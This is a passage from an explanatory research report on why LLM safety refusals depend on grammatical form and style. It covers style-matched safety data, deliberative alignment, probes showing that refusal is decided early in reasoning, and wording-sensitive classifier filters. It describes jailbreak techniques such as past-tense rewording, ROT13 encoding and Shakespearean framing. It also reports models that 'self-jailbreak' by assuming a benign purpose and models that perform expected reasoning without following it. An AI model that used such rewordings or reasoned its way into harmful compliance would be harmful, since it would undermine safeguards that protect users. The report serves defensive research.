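| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Varied safety examples worked almost as well as matching ones for lists, but for poems and legal documents, only matching examples kept the model as safe as before. SafeStyle had mixed effects on how well the models handled the new style, but its average effect was similar to that of the other defences.

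These results are again for a form included in the safety training. Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama on news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in success rate over all six styles. When the safety examples matched the style of the training data, the average fell by 1.6 points for news and 1.5 for legal documents, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 when the safety examples were in varied styles. Matching the style lowered the average by only about 0.6 points more. That average includes the style the model had trained on, so the advantage in new styles may be even smaller.

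Another experiment separates a style's meaning from its opening words. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on harmless instructions beginning "Create a list to", then tested it on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. The success rate of these requests still rose significantly. It rose much less when requests shared an opening such as "Create" but not the style. The model had mostly learned that requests for lists are harmless, however people phrase them, although the paraphrases may still have shared a word such as "list".

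The training attached mostly to a property of the meaning that has nothing to do with harm, even though it could have attached to a short, fixed sequence of words. A model that generalises by meaning can therefore still do so badly.

In the released OLMo models, style phrases that helped harmful requests succeed shared more two-word sequences with the instruction-tuning data than phrases that didn't help. But a style's familiarity can't be the whole explanation. When Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful requests, asking for a list raised the requests' average success rate across 36 models by only 1.5 percentage points, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7. Lists are surely far more common in training data than Shakespearean English, so the scarcity of unusual styles in safety training seems to matter more here.

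### Teaching the policy

With all these methods, the model has to infer from examples when it should refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that also teaches the model the company's written safety policies. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
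2. Give the model a request together with the relevant policy, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters the results.
3. Remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers, with scores from a model that has the policy.

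Earlier methods used written policies only to decide which answers to reward. The model learned from the rewards and never saw the rules.

In principle, this should make wording less important. To apply a rule, a model has to work out what the user is asking for, and that stays the same when a command is reworded as a conditional. In OpenAI's example, a user wrote to o1 in ROT13, a code that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, asking for help avoiding the police. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, identified the policy that applied, and refused.

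One example can't show generalisation, especially if the training included encoded requests. OpenAI's researchers therefore left encoded and non-English examples out of the training in one test. OpenAI says the method generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety situations, though its announcement gives no figures. The test is the right kind, because the model can't have learned a separate rule for forms it never trained on. But encoding and translation preserve a request's grammatical mood and implied purpose, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model could handle a change in either.

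Past-tense questions change both, and the o-series models handled them no better than models without this training. OpenAI hasn't published the training requests, so outsiders can't be sure that they left out past-tense questions. If they included them, the result would be even worse for the method.

The o1 models often identified the possible harm in these questions but accepted the historical purpose. A model that reasons about policies can make this mistake because a sensible policy allows discussion of history. Training on reasons may reduce reliance on wording but still leave the model too likely to accept an innocent purpose.

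OpenAI's results mostly concern other attacks. Its system card for o1 lists resistance to "known jailbreaks" among the benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people designed those attacks against models without this training, and he expects new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. He thinks the method should work well against most existing attacks, because a model that examines the request itself can often tell that it is a trick. This argument doesn't cover a plain question about the past, which contains no trick to detect.

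The model may also learn to write the expected reasoning without being guided by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to pupils who must hand in a graded reflection on their homework and describe careful research when they had used Wikipedia. OpenAI reduced the risk by selecting for good reasoning only during supervised fine-tuning, not during the reinforcement learning that followed.

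### Whether the reasoning decides

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether written reasoning affects refusals in four open reasoning models: Qwen 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. Standard collections of harmful requests had become too easy to reveal differences between these models, so the researchers used 2,500 requests from harder collections and several thousand harmless requests.

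They first trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The token itself barely predicted whether the model would refuse.

A good prediction doesn't prove that the decision is final, so Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model write eight final answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, then

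disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If a coin flip decided each answer, the average would be 0.875. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the models' average was below 0.2, and it fell further as the reasoning continued. The remaining 80% rarely changed whether the model refused.

Turning off reasoning left the majority outcome across 32 answers unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it made three of the four models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both, so no model improved on both kinds of request.

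Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, since many requests are clear. They didn't vary the wording either. But if a model has largely settled on an answer by the end of the prompt, the prompt's grammar has already had any influence it will have, and the reasoning is unlikely to correct it. They also tried several existing methods meant to make models deliberate more about safety. Those that changed behaviour mostly made models refuse more often in general, even when requests were harmless.

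Training on reasons could still be worthwhile even if the reasoning itself changes little, because training adjusts the weights and so can improve the judgement the model makes while processing the prompt. The experiments on rationale-only responses suggest this, since most of those models made fewer false refusals and none reasoned before answering.

Reasoning can also weaken refusals. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training on maths or code, reasoning models sometimes reason their way into complying with requests they should refuse. One way they do this is by assuming that the user has a benign purpose. Past-tense wording suggests an innocent purpose to the model, but these models assumed one even when nothing in the request hinted at it. It isn't clear that varying the wording of the safety examples would prevent this.

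The wording of the reasons may matter as well. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which training on safety reasoning in English alone carried over to other languages less well than training on reasoning translated into them. The suggested explanation is that the model reasons in the language of the prompt, so it learned the safe behaviour while reasoning in English and then had to reproduce it while reasoning in another language. That is only an interpretation, and so small a model may be weak in other languages anyway. Still, training on reasons did not fully carry over to languages missing from the training.

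### Teaching values earlier

Another option is to teach a model what to value before training it on refusals. Klerings and colleagues suggest moving safety training to earlier stages, or grounding it in explicit values, and cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) for both ideas. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training.

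The argument for starting early is that pretraining exposes a model to every common way of phrasing a request, while post-training is short and uses a narrow range of phrasings. A principle learned alongside varied text might therefore apply to more forms of request than a refusal learned from commands. The study's subtitle, "Improving how alignment training generalizes", describes the same aim. To support the argument about wording, though, such a method would have to improve refusals of requests in forms that its later safety examples left out, such as conditionals or past-tense questions, and not only behaviour on new topics.

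Researchers often use "generalisation" to mean transfer to new subject areas rather than to new wording. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being, to test whether good behaviour would spread beyond those situations. It did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer*. This suggests that a model can learn something broader than a list of correct responses. But the study varied the subject and not the wording, so it doesn't show that a model would refuse the same request in every grammatical form.

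### Current models and their filters

Said and Sani ran the most recent grammar tests of commercial models described here, and found that a past framing made three models from late 2025 less safe. The developers use different training methods, and none has published enough about its data to show which forms the safety examples covered, so these results can't be attributed to any particular kind of training.

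Many commercial systems run separate classifiers that block requests before the model answers, which further complicates testing. These classifiers can depend on wording too. The o1 filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion encountered blocked 78% of present-tense requests but 27% of past-tense ones. If the model behind it refused half of the remaining requests regardless of tense, users would get answers to 11% of the present-tense requests and about 37% of the past-tense ones. They might conclude that the model's refusals depended on tense when only the filter's did.

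A good filter can also hide a weakness in the model. If a model answers 2% of harmful commands and 40% of harmful conditionals, a filter that stops 95% of both reduces these rates to 0.1% and 2%. The filter makes users safer, but the lower rates aren't evidence of what the model learned. The original rates would return if someone ran the model without the filter, as anyone can with an open model.

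To measure the effect of training, researchers need to record refusals by the model separately from blocks by the filter in front of it. Jordan did this for Claude Opus 5 with harmless prompts. Doing the same with harmful requests in several grammatical forms would show whether a system's resistance to rewording comes from the model's training or from the filter.
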